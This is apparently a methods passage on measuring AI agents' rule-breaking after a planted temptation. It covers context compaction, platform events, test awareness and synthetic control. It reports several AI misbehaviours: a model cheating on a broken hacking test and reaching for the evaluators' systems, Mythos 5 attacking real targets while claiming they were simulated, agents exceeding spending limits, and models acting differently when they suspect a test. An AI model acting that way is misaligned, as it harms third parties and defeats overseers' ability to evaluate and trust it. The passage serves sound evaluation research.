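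A technical fault can also provoke rule-breaking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that it had no solution. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. If someone had planted a temptation in that run on the same day, the cheating would have looked like an effect of the temptation in a before-and-after comparison.

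### Context compaction

Researchers have measured the effects of context compaction in more detail than those of most other events in the table. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. The agent loses any rule that the summary omits and that exists nowhere else.

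Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked three rules against cheating in long programming tasks. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

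The researchers also examined 44 sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. Summaries dropped 6 percent of the users' feature requests but 37 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from its files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. The same is true of the shop's spending limit.

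In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents behave differently after losing a rule. Each agent received a rule, did a long stretch of ordinary work and then got a request that the rule forbade. Across seven models and nine tasks, the violation rate was zero when agents had the full history and 30 percent when compaction had replaced it with a summary. In one task, which set a spending limit of 100 dollars, the rate rose by 43 percentage points, though each condition had only 21 episodes.

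The missing rule seems to explain most of this increase. In a follow-up test with one model, violations occurred in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also supports this explanation, reporting that no agent exceeded its authority in 100 runs whose summaries kept all the constraints. By the formula for zero counts, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 percent.

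Compaction should therefore cause a step in the violation rate at a time recorded in the log. Compliance with rules can also decline gradually. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, a study of 12 models, found that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 of a conversation to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100 percent. Chen saw no such decay in an uncompressed history, but that test used one model and only 5,900 tokens. In a run as long as the shop's, an analyst should expect both a gradual rise and occasional steps in the violation rate.

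Compaction also affects how to interpret a violation. Suppose a summary on day 38 drops the spending limit, the shop has no large orders for two days, and the agent uses the supplier's credit on day 41. The message caused the purchase, but the purchase is weak evidence of whether the agent would knowingly break a rule. In Chen's experiment, agents that had never received the rules took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time, because most of the forbidden actions were ordinary, helpful ones. The experimenter should check whether the rule was still in the agent's context at the moment of injection.

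The injection can also affect which rules a compaction drops. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule could not explain why it started. They suggest that an agent already in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule in its summary. If the shop's agent uses the credit account on day 41 and then writes a summary without the spending limit, the loss of that rule is part of the message's effect. Adjusting for that compaction would remove some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Adjustment makes sense only for events that would have happened in the same way without the injection.

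### Six instruction changes on Moltbook

*Form Without Function*, the Moltbook study, shows how quickly coincident events accumulate outside a laboratory. Five of its six instruction changes fell within 26 days of each other, so the seven-day windows around them overlap.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security breach also forced the platform offline for about 44 hours, until about 13:25 UTC on February 3. The paper dates the start of the shutdown to January 31 in one place and February 1 in another. Only February 1 fits, because a shutdown that began at the stated time on January 31 would have lasted about 68 hours. When the site came back, every agent's owner had to reconnect it by hand. Two days later, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments in a single day.

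*Form Without Function* does not take the outage into account. The table shows what else falls inside the windows of the five later changes.

| Change | Also in the period before | Also in the period after |
|---|---|---|
| Check-ins every 30 minutes, February 5 | Comment limit of January 31, outage | Comment flood, limits on new agents |
| Limits on new agents, February 8 | Outage, new check-in schedule, comment flood | Posting surge of February 11 and 12 |
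| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion, February 14 | Limits on new agents, posting surge | None of the other changes |
| Verification challenges and looser rules on following, February 25 | None of the other changes | Start of the redesigned checklist |
| Redesigned checklist, around March 1 | Higher posting after February 25 | Only four days of data |

The February 8 limits allowed each agent 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, or 88 percent. Posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. That average is still above the limit of 3, so the platform cannot have enforced the post limit strictly. Nearly all of the drop came from comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4.

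A limit of 20 comments does not easily explain a fall to an average of 0.4. If the limit alone had caused the fall, no more than 2 percent of new agents could have been reaching 20 comments before it, and those few would have had to write nearly 1,500 comments each on their first day. That is possible on a platform with comment floods, but the study does not report how comments were distributed among agents. The limits applied only to new agents, yet comments across the whole platform fell from a peak of 2.2 million in a day between February 4 and 6 to below 10,000 a day on February 11 and 12, which also suggests a broader cause. New agents' comments did fall in the collected data, but it is unknown how much of that fall the limits caused.

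On February 14 the platform told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community, m/general. Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83 percent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. These figures imply that other posts also fell, by 79 percent, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was 18 percent lower.

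The ban might account for a reduction of 18 percent, with the rest due to whatever reduced posting overall. The week before the ban included the surge of February 11 and 12, when agents created up to 148,897 posts a day across the platform. Some fall from that peak was likely even without the ban. Platforms often introduce rules in response to a spike, which makes a before-and-after comparison especially misleading.

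Posts rose 160 percent, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, after the bundled change of February 25. That bundle included verification challenges, which one would expect to discourage posting. The date of the first challenges is also uncertain, because 60 percent of posts in the week before the change already had the status "verified." Either the platform was already checking posts, or the researchers recorded a status assigned later.

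The last change replaced the agents' checklist with one that told them not to post merely because time had passed. Posts fell by 48 percent, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. The researchers put the redesign at around March 1 but split the data at March 5, the date of the first archived copy that contains it, so up to four days of the "before" period may have come after the change. That period also followed the late-February rise, and 17,616 a day is still 45 percent above the rate before that rise. The redesign may have reduced posting, but the end of a temporary surge would look the same, and four days of later data are too few to tell which happened.

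### When the agents themselves change

The Moltbook averages also cover different agents at different times. Of the agents with at least five actions, 93 percent had stopped acting at least two days before the data ended. The largest group was last active around February 1 and 2, which *Form Without Function* attributes to a burst of growth that did not last. The outage is another likely explanation, since an agent whose owner never reconnected it could not return.

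The agents that did return after the restart behaved differently as a group. Comparing January 27 to 31 with February 3 to 5, Li found that promotional posts rose from 20 to 28 percent of the total, while casual social posts fell by 60 percent. (The article gives conflicting accounts of whether agents prompted by people or agents on automatic schedules came back first.)

An analyst can reduce this problem by following the same agents before and after a change, although agents that stay may differ from those that leave. The membership doesn't change in a single run, but the shop's suppliers, customers or sub-agents still can, and any average across them has the same problem.

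### Precautions before the injection

The first defense is a time-stamped event log covering every kind of event in the table at the start of this section. Each entry needs to record when the event occurred and when the agent first encountered it, because these can be days apart. For example, an owner may edit an instruction on day 38 that the agent first reads on day 41. The log should also contain every compaction summary in full and a fingerprint of each instruction file, so that changes are visible even if the file's name stays the same. The Moltbook study had only 12 archived copies of the main checklist over five weeks, so it could date the final change only approximately.

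Someone who has not seen the violation rates should decide which events matter, because an analyst who starts with an unexplained jump can nearly always find something that happened that day to explain it.

The experimenter should inject the temptation well away from scheduled changes. If the owner plans a software update for day 42, the experimenter should delay the message until well after it. Choosing the date at random from a set of days with no changes scheduled nearby also prevents the experimenter from picking a moment when the agent already seems unstable, though an unexpected event could still coincide with the injection.

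A nearby event is costly even when the analyst knows about it. Suppose a compaction on day 44 permanently changes the shop's violation rate, and the analyst gives the message and the compaction a separate level change each. Only days 41 to 43 then show the message's effect alone. With independent days, a standard deviation of 1.0 and no trend, the standard error of the message's effect rises from 0.27 to

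$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.60,$$

and the smallest jump the analyst could reliably detect rises from about 0.8 to 1.7. If the compaction falls on the same day as the message, the two level changes are identical in the data and no regression can separate them.

The experimenter can prevent some of these events by keeping the same versions of the model, harness, tool descriptions and instructions for the whole run. The model that writes the summaries also needs to stay fixed, which is easy to overlook. When Chen had different models write the summaries, one agent's violation rate rose from 7 percent with summaries by its own model, GLM-5.1, to 53 percent with summaries by a DeepSeek model. A provider that switched to a cheaper summarizer without notice could therefore cause a large jump in violations even if the agent stayed the same.

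The effect of compaction also depends on where the owner's rule is placed. Compaction did not increase violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. Moving the shop's spending limit to the system message would therefore remove one change that could coincide with the injection. An experimenter who wants to study the shop as its owner runs it should instead leave the limit where it is and record when it disappears.

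### Precautions in the analysis

The analyst can exclude a transition window, a short period in which an outage or update is still disrupting the series. The analyst has to set the exclusion rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they could remove whichever days weaken the conclusion. For example, the rule could exclude any day on which the approval system was down for more than an hour.

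Excluding the disturbed days only helps if enough ordinary days remain and the disturbance is temporary. In the week before Moltbook limited new agents, excluding the outage leaves four full days, February 4 to 7, and the new check-in schedule and the comment flood both started on February 5. Some agents also never came back after the outage, and excluding it would not correct for their absence.

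Another check is to measure a second outcome that the suspected coincident event would affect but the temptation should not. If both outcomes change together, the event is the more likely cause. Posts in m/general about subjects other than cryptocurrency were such an outcome, because the ban on cryptocurrency promotion gave agents no reason to write fewer of them.

For the shop, a rule about which channel to use for status reports would be a good choice. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of such a rule and of the spending limit by the same 43 percentage points, and a supplier's credit account gives the agent no reason to send its reports elsewhere. If 2 percent of reports go to the wrong channel before day 41 and 30 percent do afterward, the agent has probably lost its instructions. If the share stays at 2 percent while unapproved spending rises, a general loss of instructions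 is unlikely, though a summary could still have dropped the spending limit alone.

A comparison outcome can mislead if the temptation makes the agent careless about everything, because the comparison outcome then changes too, and subtracting that change removes a real effect. Reporting the change in each of several comparison outcomes is therefore better than treating any one of them as an exact correction.

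The last defense is an untreated comparison series, such as a second shop with the same model and harness that receives no message. Suppose the first shop averages 1.5 violations per 100 actions above its forecast over days 41 to 60, and the second averages 0.9 above its own. The estimated effect of the message is the difference, 0.6 violations per 100 actions. A model update that affects both shops equally doesn't change this difference. On Moltbook, established agents could have served as the comparison for limits that applied only to new agents.

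The second shop does not control for events that happen in only one shop, such as context compaction. Two agents rarely compact their context on the same day because the timing depends on how quickly each agent's history grows. A single comparison shop also adds its own noise, which is a reason to use a weighted combination of several.

### What the message brings with it

These defenses deal with events that happen alongside the injection, but they do not remove the effects of the message's surprise and interruption, or of the text it adds to the context.

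The added text can trigger a compaction. Suppose the shop's harness compacts at 160,000 tokens, one of the thresholds Salle and colleagues tested, and the context grows by 8,000 tokens a day. If the supplier's message comes with 12,000 tokens of account statements, the next compaction happens a day and a half early, as it would with a harmless message of the same length.

Surprise alone can also register as a change in behavior. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, hold long conversations with three larger ones. After 30 undisturbed turns, they inserted contradictions, changes of topic or remarks that did not follow from anything before. They tracked a quantity called bi-predictability,

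$$P = \frac{I(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}.$$

$S$ is the conversation so far, $A$ is the small model's reply, and $S'$ is the larger model's next prompt. Each $H$ measures how varied one of these is, and $I$ measures how much $S$ and $A$ together help predict $S'$. $P$ is zero if $S'$ is unrelated to $S$ and $A$, and it cannot exceed one half.

All three kinds of insertion disturbed $P$ in every trial with every partner, usually lowering it sharply and occasionally raising it. None of them gave the small model anything to gain by misbehaving. An experimenter who had planted a temptation at turn 31 and measured only $P$ would have seen a disturbance and might have attributed it to the temptation.

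The experiment used only one small model. $P$ is computed from word-like units of text and does not measure misconduct. A count of unapproved purchases would probably be less sensitive to surprise. But comparison with a neutral injection is more important when a measure responds to a broader range of changes in behavior.

For the shop, the neutral injection might be an unexpected message from the same supplier, as long as the tempting one and sent at the same time of day. In it, the supplier could say that it has moved its warehouse and attach a list of delivery routes. The neutral message should require about as much work from the agent as the tempting one, and it should ask for a reply if the tempting one does.

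It is best to send the neutral message in a separate, similar run. Sending both messages to the same shop saves a run, but the first may change how the agent reacts to the second. An agent that received a harmless message on day 20 may be less surprised on day 41, or may have learned that unexpected messages from this supplier are genuine. If the experimenter has several shops, they can measure this effect by randomizing which message comes first.

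Comparing the shop with a second one that receives a neutral message reduces precision. In the segmented regression, the tempting message had an average effect of 0.975 with a standard error of 0.49. If the neutral message raises violations by 0.4 in the second shop, with the same standard error, the estimated effect of the temptation itself is 0.575. Its standard error is $0.49 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.69$, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.8 to 1.9. Detecting a difference of this size 80 percent of the time would take about a dozen such pairs of shops. With one pair, the experimenter can report the effect of the message and say roughly how much of it a harmless message might have produced.

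### Suspicion of a test

A neutral message, such as a new warehouse address, cannot fully control for the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, because an exposed credit account looks like a test and the neutral message doesn't. The more tempting the opportunity, the more likely the agent is to suspect a test.

Current models often wonder whether they are being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model could consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure does not show how often suspicion changed its behavior.

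*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the results. In 43 percent of transcripts, the score indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of in which direction, or by how much, the choices changed.

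There is a simple reason to expect suspicion to lower the measured rate of misbehavior. Training and evaluation penalize models that break rules, so a model that suspects a test has more reason to behave well than one that expects nobody to check. If $s$ is the share of opportunities in which the agent suspects a test, the measured rate is

$$r = s\,r_{\text{suspicious}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{unsuspecting}}.$$

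Suppose an agent takes 20 percent of forbidden opportunities it believes are real and 2 percent of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious 43 percent of the time, the measured rate is about 12 percent. If it is suspicious 96 percent of the time, the rate is 2.7 percent, and an experimenter could conclude that an agent with a serious problem is nearly safe.

Comparing the agent with its own past does not remove this bias, because the agent may first become suspicious at the injection. Suppose the credit account by itself would add 1.5 violations per 100 actions, but the agent also becomes more careful about all its spending and commits 1.0 fewer. The analyst would see an increase of 0.5, which 20 days of data cannot distinguish from chance. If the agent reacted slightly more strongly, the temptation would seem to have improved its behavior. If unrelated violations, such as misdirected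 reports, fell at the same time, that would be a warning sign of this bias.

Suspicion can also make behavior worse. During AISI's hacking tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

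XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested was responsible. An experimenter with a single run faces the same ambiguity when an agent ignores the temptation. The evidence is stronger if the agent gives in. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that the situation is simulated.

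The experimenter can search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and compare their frequency before and after the injection. This will miss suspicion that the agent does not write down. Analyzing only the runs in which the agent expressed no suspicion would also be a mistake, because agents that look closely at a strange message may differ in other ways from those that don't. Making the temptation less conspicuous is more promising. If the shop's agent regularly receives account statements and misdirected messages during the baseline, another one on day 41 gives it less reason to suspect a test.

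## Building a synthetic control from other runs

A comparison shop removes the effect of a shared event, such as a holiday rush, only if the event would have changed both shops equally. A gift shop and a printer paper shop, for instance, may respond differently. Synthetic control reduces this problem by weighting several untreated shops, the donors, so that together they track the treated shop before the injection.

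### The procedure

The analyst first chooses the donor pool and lists what the weighted average should match. The list usually contains the outcome in several stretches of the baseline, along with fixed traits that help predict it, such as the owner's spending limit or the usual number of orders a day. Let $X_{hj}$ be the value of item $h$ for shop $j$, where shop 1 is the treated shop and shops 2 to $J+1$ are the donors. The weights $w_j$ are the ones that minimize

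$$\sum_h v_h \left(X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj}\right)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

The number $v_h$ sets how much item $h$ counts. A simple choice, according to Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, is to divide by each item's variance, so that an item measured in large units doesn't dominate. The estimated effect on day $t$ after the injection is the treated shop's outcome minus the weighted average of the donors' outcomes:

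$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

The table applies this to the treated shop and three donors, using average violations per 100 actions in 20-day blocks. The treated shop's values are rounded from the segmented regression. The weights match only the two baseline blocks, to keep the example short.

| Shop | Days 1 to 20 | Days 21 to 40 | Days 41 to 60 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
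| Treated | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | |
| Donor A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Donor B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Donor C | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | |

Half of A plus half of B reproduces both baseline values exactly, and no other weights do. The same mixture averages 4.8 over the last 20 days, so the estimated effect of the message is 5.5 − 4.8 = 0.7. A simple average of the three donors would be a poor comparison because it falls from 3.3 to 3.0 during the baseline, while the treated shop's rate rises. It would put the effect at 1.8.

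The straight-line projection gave an effect of 0.975 because it put the untempted shop's average at 4.525. The donors' results suggest a reason for the gap. If A and B had each risen by as much as they did between their two baseline blocks, they would have reached 3.0 and 6.0, averaging 4.5, almost the same as the projection. Instead they reached 3.2 and 6.4, although neither received the message. A holiday rush or a model update that raised violations in all the shops after day 40 would explain the difference.

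The gap could also be due to chance. With daily noise of 1.0, the two forecasts would often differ by 0.3 even if nothing had happened to the donors. The analyst should look for the event in the log before treating the lower figure as a correction.

If the weights were known in advance, the standard error of the 0.7 estimate would be about 0.27. The real uncertainty is larger, because the analyst estimated the weights from noisy data. Applying the same procedure to each donor, as though it had received the message, gives a better idea of how large an effect can arise by chance.

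The weights depend only on baseline data, so the experimenter can publish them on day 40, before sending the message. Abadie recommends this kind of registration to guard against choosing an analysis for its results. Unlike the straight-line forecast, the predicted rates can't be calculated until the donors have finished their last 20 days.

Usually only a few donors receive any weight. Abadie's example is a 2015 study in which he, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated the economic cost of the 1990 reunification to West Germany. Their synthetic West Germany was 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. The other 11 countries in the donor pool received zero weight. An ordinary regression on the same data gave four countries negative weights, which are hard to interpret. In an agent study, a short list of donors lets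 the analyst read the complete logs of A and B and check whether anything unusual happened in either.

### Why a match before the injection should last

Matching the past is useful only if the mixture would have continued to track the treated shop. The usual justification is a factor model, which Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller introduced for this purpose in 2010, in a study of California's 1988 tobacco control program. For the shops, the model describes the violation rate without the message as

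$$Y_{jt}(0) = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

- $\delta_t$ is a change that affects every shop equally, such as a model update that makes all the agents slightly more careless.
- $Z_j$ contains the shop's known traits, and $\theta_t$ is how much they matter on day $t$. A low spending limit, for example, might matter more when orders are large.
- $\mu_j$ is how strongly the shop responds to a shared influence that nobody measured, and $\lambda_t$ is the strength of that influence on day $t$.
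- $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise that belongs to one shop on one day.

Suppose the weighted donors have the same known traits and the same sensitivity $\mu$ as the treated shop. The first three terms then cancel, and all that remains of the difference is noise, which averages zero:

$$Y_{1t}(0) - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt} = \varepsilon_{1t} - \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

This works even if the shared influence becomes much stronger after day 40. A comparison that assumes parallel trends would fail in that case, because the shops would respond by different amounts.

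The analyst cannot observe $\mu_j$ and relies on the baseline outcomes to reveal it. The shared influence rises and falls many times during a long baseline, so a mixture with the wrong sensitivity is unlikely to follow the treated shop throughout, but a few lucky noise values can hide the mismatch if the baseline is short. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller derived an upper limit on the resulting bias, which increases with the size of the noise relative to the number of baseline periods, the number of donors, and the number of unmeasured influences. Leaving a relevant known trait out of the match adds another unmeasured influence.

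The limit applies only when the match is close. Abadie stresses that a long baseline does not remove the bias from a poor match, and Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller advise against using the method in that case.

The exact match in the shop example is weak evidence. If we plot the shops with one axis for each block, the three donors form a triangle, and the method can exactly match any shop inside it or on its edge. Eight blocks of five days would be a more demanding test, though each block's average would be about twice as noisy.

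### How the weights come to fit chance

Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022) show this problem in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, using simulated data in which the true effect is zero. Each unit shares its underlying movements with exactly one other unit, so the correct synthetic control puts all its weight on the treated unit's partner. The table shows one simulated dataset for each combination of baseline length and number of donors.

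| Baseline periods | Donors | Match in the baseline | Weight on the correct donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | Good | Close to 1 |
| 4 | 19 | Perfect | 0.79 |
| 20 | 199 | Better than with 19 donors | 0.53 |
| 4 | 199 | Perfect | 0 |

The synthetic control matched the baseline more closely as its estimates got worse. With four periods and 199 donors, it fitted the baseline perfectly without using the correct donor, and its later errors were very large.

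In another set of simulations with 20 baseline periods and 19 donors, the correct donor received almost all the weight when the noise was small but less than half when it was large. When the underlying movements were lasting instead of temporary, the correct donor's weight was close to 1 at every noise level tested, because units that drift apart are easier to distinguish.

Looser rules for the weights can make overfitting worse. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida compared three versions of the method on a dataset with 15 baseline periods and 19 donors. The standard version had a typical error of 0.23 in the baseline and 0.33 afterward. Adding a constant, so that the synthetic control could sit above or below the treated unit, lowered the baseline error to 0.14 but raised the later error to 0.44. Also removing all limits on the weights lowered the baseline error to zero but raised the later error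 to 0.54.

More flexible weights can predict better when the analyst has more data. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 500 real film viewers, then used the relationships among the simulated ratings to predict how the real viewers would rate a film. Predictions from ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients to limit the influence of noise, had an average correlation of 0.52 with the real ratings. Synthetic control weights reached 0.44, the lowest of ten methods but still better than the 0.35 from using the simulated ratings directly. The study predicts across films, not time, and has far more data than an analyst with a few agent runs.

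Synthetic controls were designed for large units such as countries and states, whose totals average out most individual noise. A single shop with two or three violations a day is much noisier. An experimenter can reduce the risk of fitting noise by averaging over several days, using a few similar donors and extending the baseline. The analyst can also hold back part of the baseline, choosing the weights from days 1 to 20 and checking how well they predict days 21 to 40. In Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida's simulations, the error in such a held-back period was a good indicator of the error after the treatment.

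If the agent is so well behaved that the treated shop's baseline is all zeros, every donor with no violations matches it perfectly, and so does any mixture of them. The match therefore doesn't show which shops would respond to events in the same way. Abadie describes a version of the method that penalizes each donor for its own differences from the treated unit, which can settle the choice of weights if the analyst also matches on traits such as the spending limit. Otherwise, it is more honest to give all the zero-violation donors equal weight.

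### When no mixture matches closely

*Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that a moderately close match can leave a bias that never disappears. Minimizing the baseline gap involves both matching the treated shop's response to shared influences and averaging out the donors' noise. Noise is lowest when the weights are spread evenly, so the weights that minimize the gap are more even than the ones that would best match the treated shop's response.

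Suppose donor D responds to a shared seasonal influence exactly as the treated shop does, and donor E doesn't respond at all. All the weight should go to D. If $V$ is the variance of the seasonal influence and $\sigma^2$ that of the daily noise, then with an extremely long baseline the weight $w$ on D minimizes

$$V(1-w)^2 + \sigma^2\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right).$$

When the two variances are equal, the solution is $w = 2/3$. If the season then adds 1.5 violations to the treated shop's rate after day 40, it adds only 1.0 to the synthetic control, and the analyst finds an effect of 0.5 that does not exist. More days of data would not shrink this error, but less noise would. With a noise variance one-tenth as large, $w$ rises to 0.92.

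The bias appears when the treatment coincides with a change in the shared influence. Ferman and Pinto simulated this bias using a model fitted to monthly employment data for US states. The true effect was zero, and the treated state was among the most sensitive to one shared influence, which shifted after the treatment. The synthetic control's bias was 1.14 with 120 baseline months and still 0.81 with 480. It was much smaller for moderately sensitive states.

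An experimenter has two defenses that economists rarely have. The first is to choose the injection date at random, so that it has no systematic connection with the season. This removes the bias only on average over many possible draws. The second is to pick the treated shop at random from those in the middle of the range, instead of tempting the most careless or most careful agent.

A shared trend can also make a match look better than it is. If every agent's violation rate rises as its memory fills up, almost any mixture of shops will rise along with the treated one. Ferman and Pinto recommend checking the match again after removing the trend, for example by subtracting the donors' average from every series. When they did this with the Basque data, the match was still reasonably good, but less impressive than in the original series.

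#### Matching changes instead of levels

Suppose the treated shop had averaged 1.0 and 2.0 in its two baseline blocks. No mixture of the three donors could match this, because none was below 2.0 in the first block. Ferman and Pinto suggest subtracting each shop's baseline average before choosing the weights, which matches changes and ignores differences in level. In their employment simulations, this lowered the bias to 1.04 with 120 months and 0.68 with 480. It removed nearly all the bias when the only problem was the treated state's extreme level.

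Subtracting the average also discards information. With two blocks, only the change between them remains for each shop. A mixture of half A and half B matches the treated shop's change of 1.0, but so does a mixture of eight-ninths B and one-ninth C. The first mixture predicts a later average of 3.3 and the second predicts 3.6. An analyst who matches changes therefore needs more baseline periods.

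#### Augmented synthetic control

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, estimate the bias from an imperfect match and subtract it. The analyst fits a model $m_t$ to the donors that predicts the outcome on day $t$ from the baseline outcomes. The counterfactual becomes

$$\sum_j w_j Y_{jt} - \left(\sum_j w_j\, m_t(X_j) - m_t(X_1)\right).$$

The expression in large parentheses is the estimated bias, the predicted gap between the synthetic control and the treated shop. Suppose the best available mixture was 0.4 above the treated shop during the baseline, and among the donors an extra 1.0 in the baseline goes with an extra 0.8 later. The estimated bias is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Subtracting it lowers the counterfactual and raises the estimated effect by that amount. When the match is exact, as in the first example, the correction from a linear model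 is zero.

The analyst can in principle use any prediction model, but *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) notes that ridge regression has good statistical properties here. Using ridge regression is equivalent to allowing some negative weights. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* explains that this permits limited extrapolation beyond the range of the donors. For the shop, the analyst would have to assume that the relationship between early and later violations among careless agents also holds for an agent more careful than any of them.

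#### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the treated unit's change with the average change among the untreated units. In the first example, the treated shop rose by 2.5 from its baseline average of 3.0, and the three donors rose by an average of 0.53, so the estimated effect is about 2.0. This is much larger than 0.7 because donor C, whose rate was falling, gets the same weight as the other donors.

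Synthetic difference-in-differences replaces the simple averages with weighted ones. As *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) describes it, the method weights the baseline periods as well as the donors, choosing the period weights $\ell_s$ so that the donors' baseline outcomes predict their later ones. If bars denote averages after the injection, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \left(\bar Y_1 - \sum_s \ell_s Y_{1s}\right) - \sum_j w_j \left(\bar Y_j - \sum_s \ell_s Y_{js}\right).$$

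In the example, all the period weight goes to days 21 to 40, because the donors' second blocks predict their later rates better than their first blocks do. The treated shop's rate rose by 2.0 from that block, and the rate for the equal mixture of A and B rose by 1.3, so the effect is again 0.7. The period weights make no difference when the match is exact.

Period weights matter when the match is imperfect and behavior drifts, since an agent's conduct in the last week before the injection may be more informative than its conduct in the first week. One drawback is that the weights depend on the donors' later outcomes, so the experimenter can publish the rule for calculating them before the injection but not the weights themselves.

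### When a simple average is enough

An experimenter who starts ten copies of the same agent in the same environment has an ordinary control group. If the runs differ only because the model's replies vary by chance, each one is an equally good comparison. Fitted weights then have nothing real to find, and they usually make the estimate less precise. With independent daily noise of 1.0 and 20 days after the injection, the standard error of the effect is

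$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \sum_j w_j^2}{20}},$$

which is 0.23 for ten equally weighted donors and 0.27 when two donors share all the weight.

Small early differences can last, however. Two shops may start out identical, but if one agent writes in its notes on day 3 that small overruns don't need approval, it may follow that note for weeks. To check whether such differences persist during the baseline, the analyst can correlate each run's average for days 1 to 20 with its average for days 21 to 40, across all the runs. The expected correlation is about 0.17 if the runs' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.83 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

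If some shops are always higher than others, subtracting each shop's baseline average is enough. With ten donors and a spread of 0.5 between shops, comparing the later rates directly would give a typical error of 0.57, and subtracting the baseline averages would halve it to 0.29. Fitted weights are worth the added risk when the shops also differ in how fast they drift or how strongly they respond to shared events.

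The choice of weights also affects how many donors to use. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida recommend a small pool of similar units because fitted weights are more likely to match noise when the pool is large. Equal weights don't have this problem, so an experimenter who can produce 50 identical runs should use all of them.

### Choosing the donor runs

A donor should go through the same shared events as the treated run, at the same stage of the run. This leads to four requirements.

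- The donors should use the same model version and settings. Otherwise a provider's update could change the treated run and leave the donors as they were.
- They should have the same tools, harness and type of memory, since these affect both drift and the options for breaking a rule.
- They should run on the same calendar dates, so that holidays, news and outages at the provider reach all of them together.
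- They should be the same age. An agent on day 41 of its run has a fuller memory, and has been through more compactions, than an agent on day 11.

The last two requirements conflict when runs start at different times. If a donor started 30 days before the treated shop, its day 71 falls on the treated shop's day 41. The analyst can match the dates or the ages but not both. Starting all the runs on the same day solves this. Archived runs don't meet the date requirement, and they often used an older model version too.

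To prevent spillover, a donor also should not trade with the treated shop or share its customers.

Abadie advises removing a donor that had a large shock of a kind that would not have affected the treated unit. A donor whose owner happened to raise its spending limit on day 45 should clearly be removed. A donor whose summary drops the spending limit during context compaction on day 45 is different, because the treated shop could have lost its limit in the same way, with or without the message. Removing every donor that lost a rule would compare the treated shop with agents that had been unusually lucky. The experimenter should decide in advance which shocks disqualify a donor.

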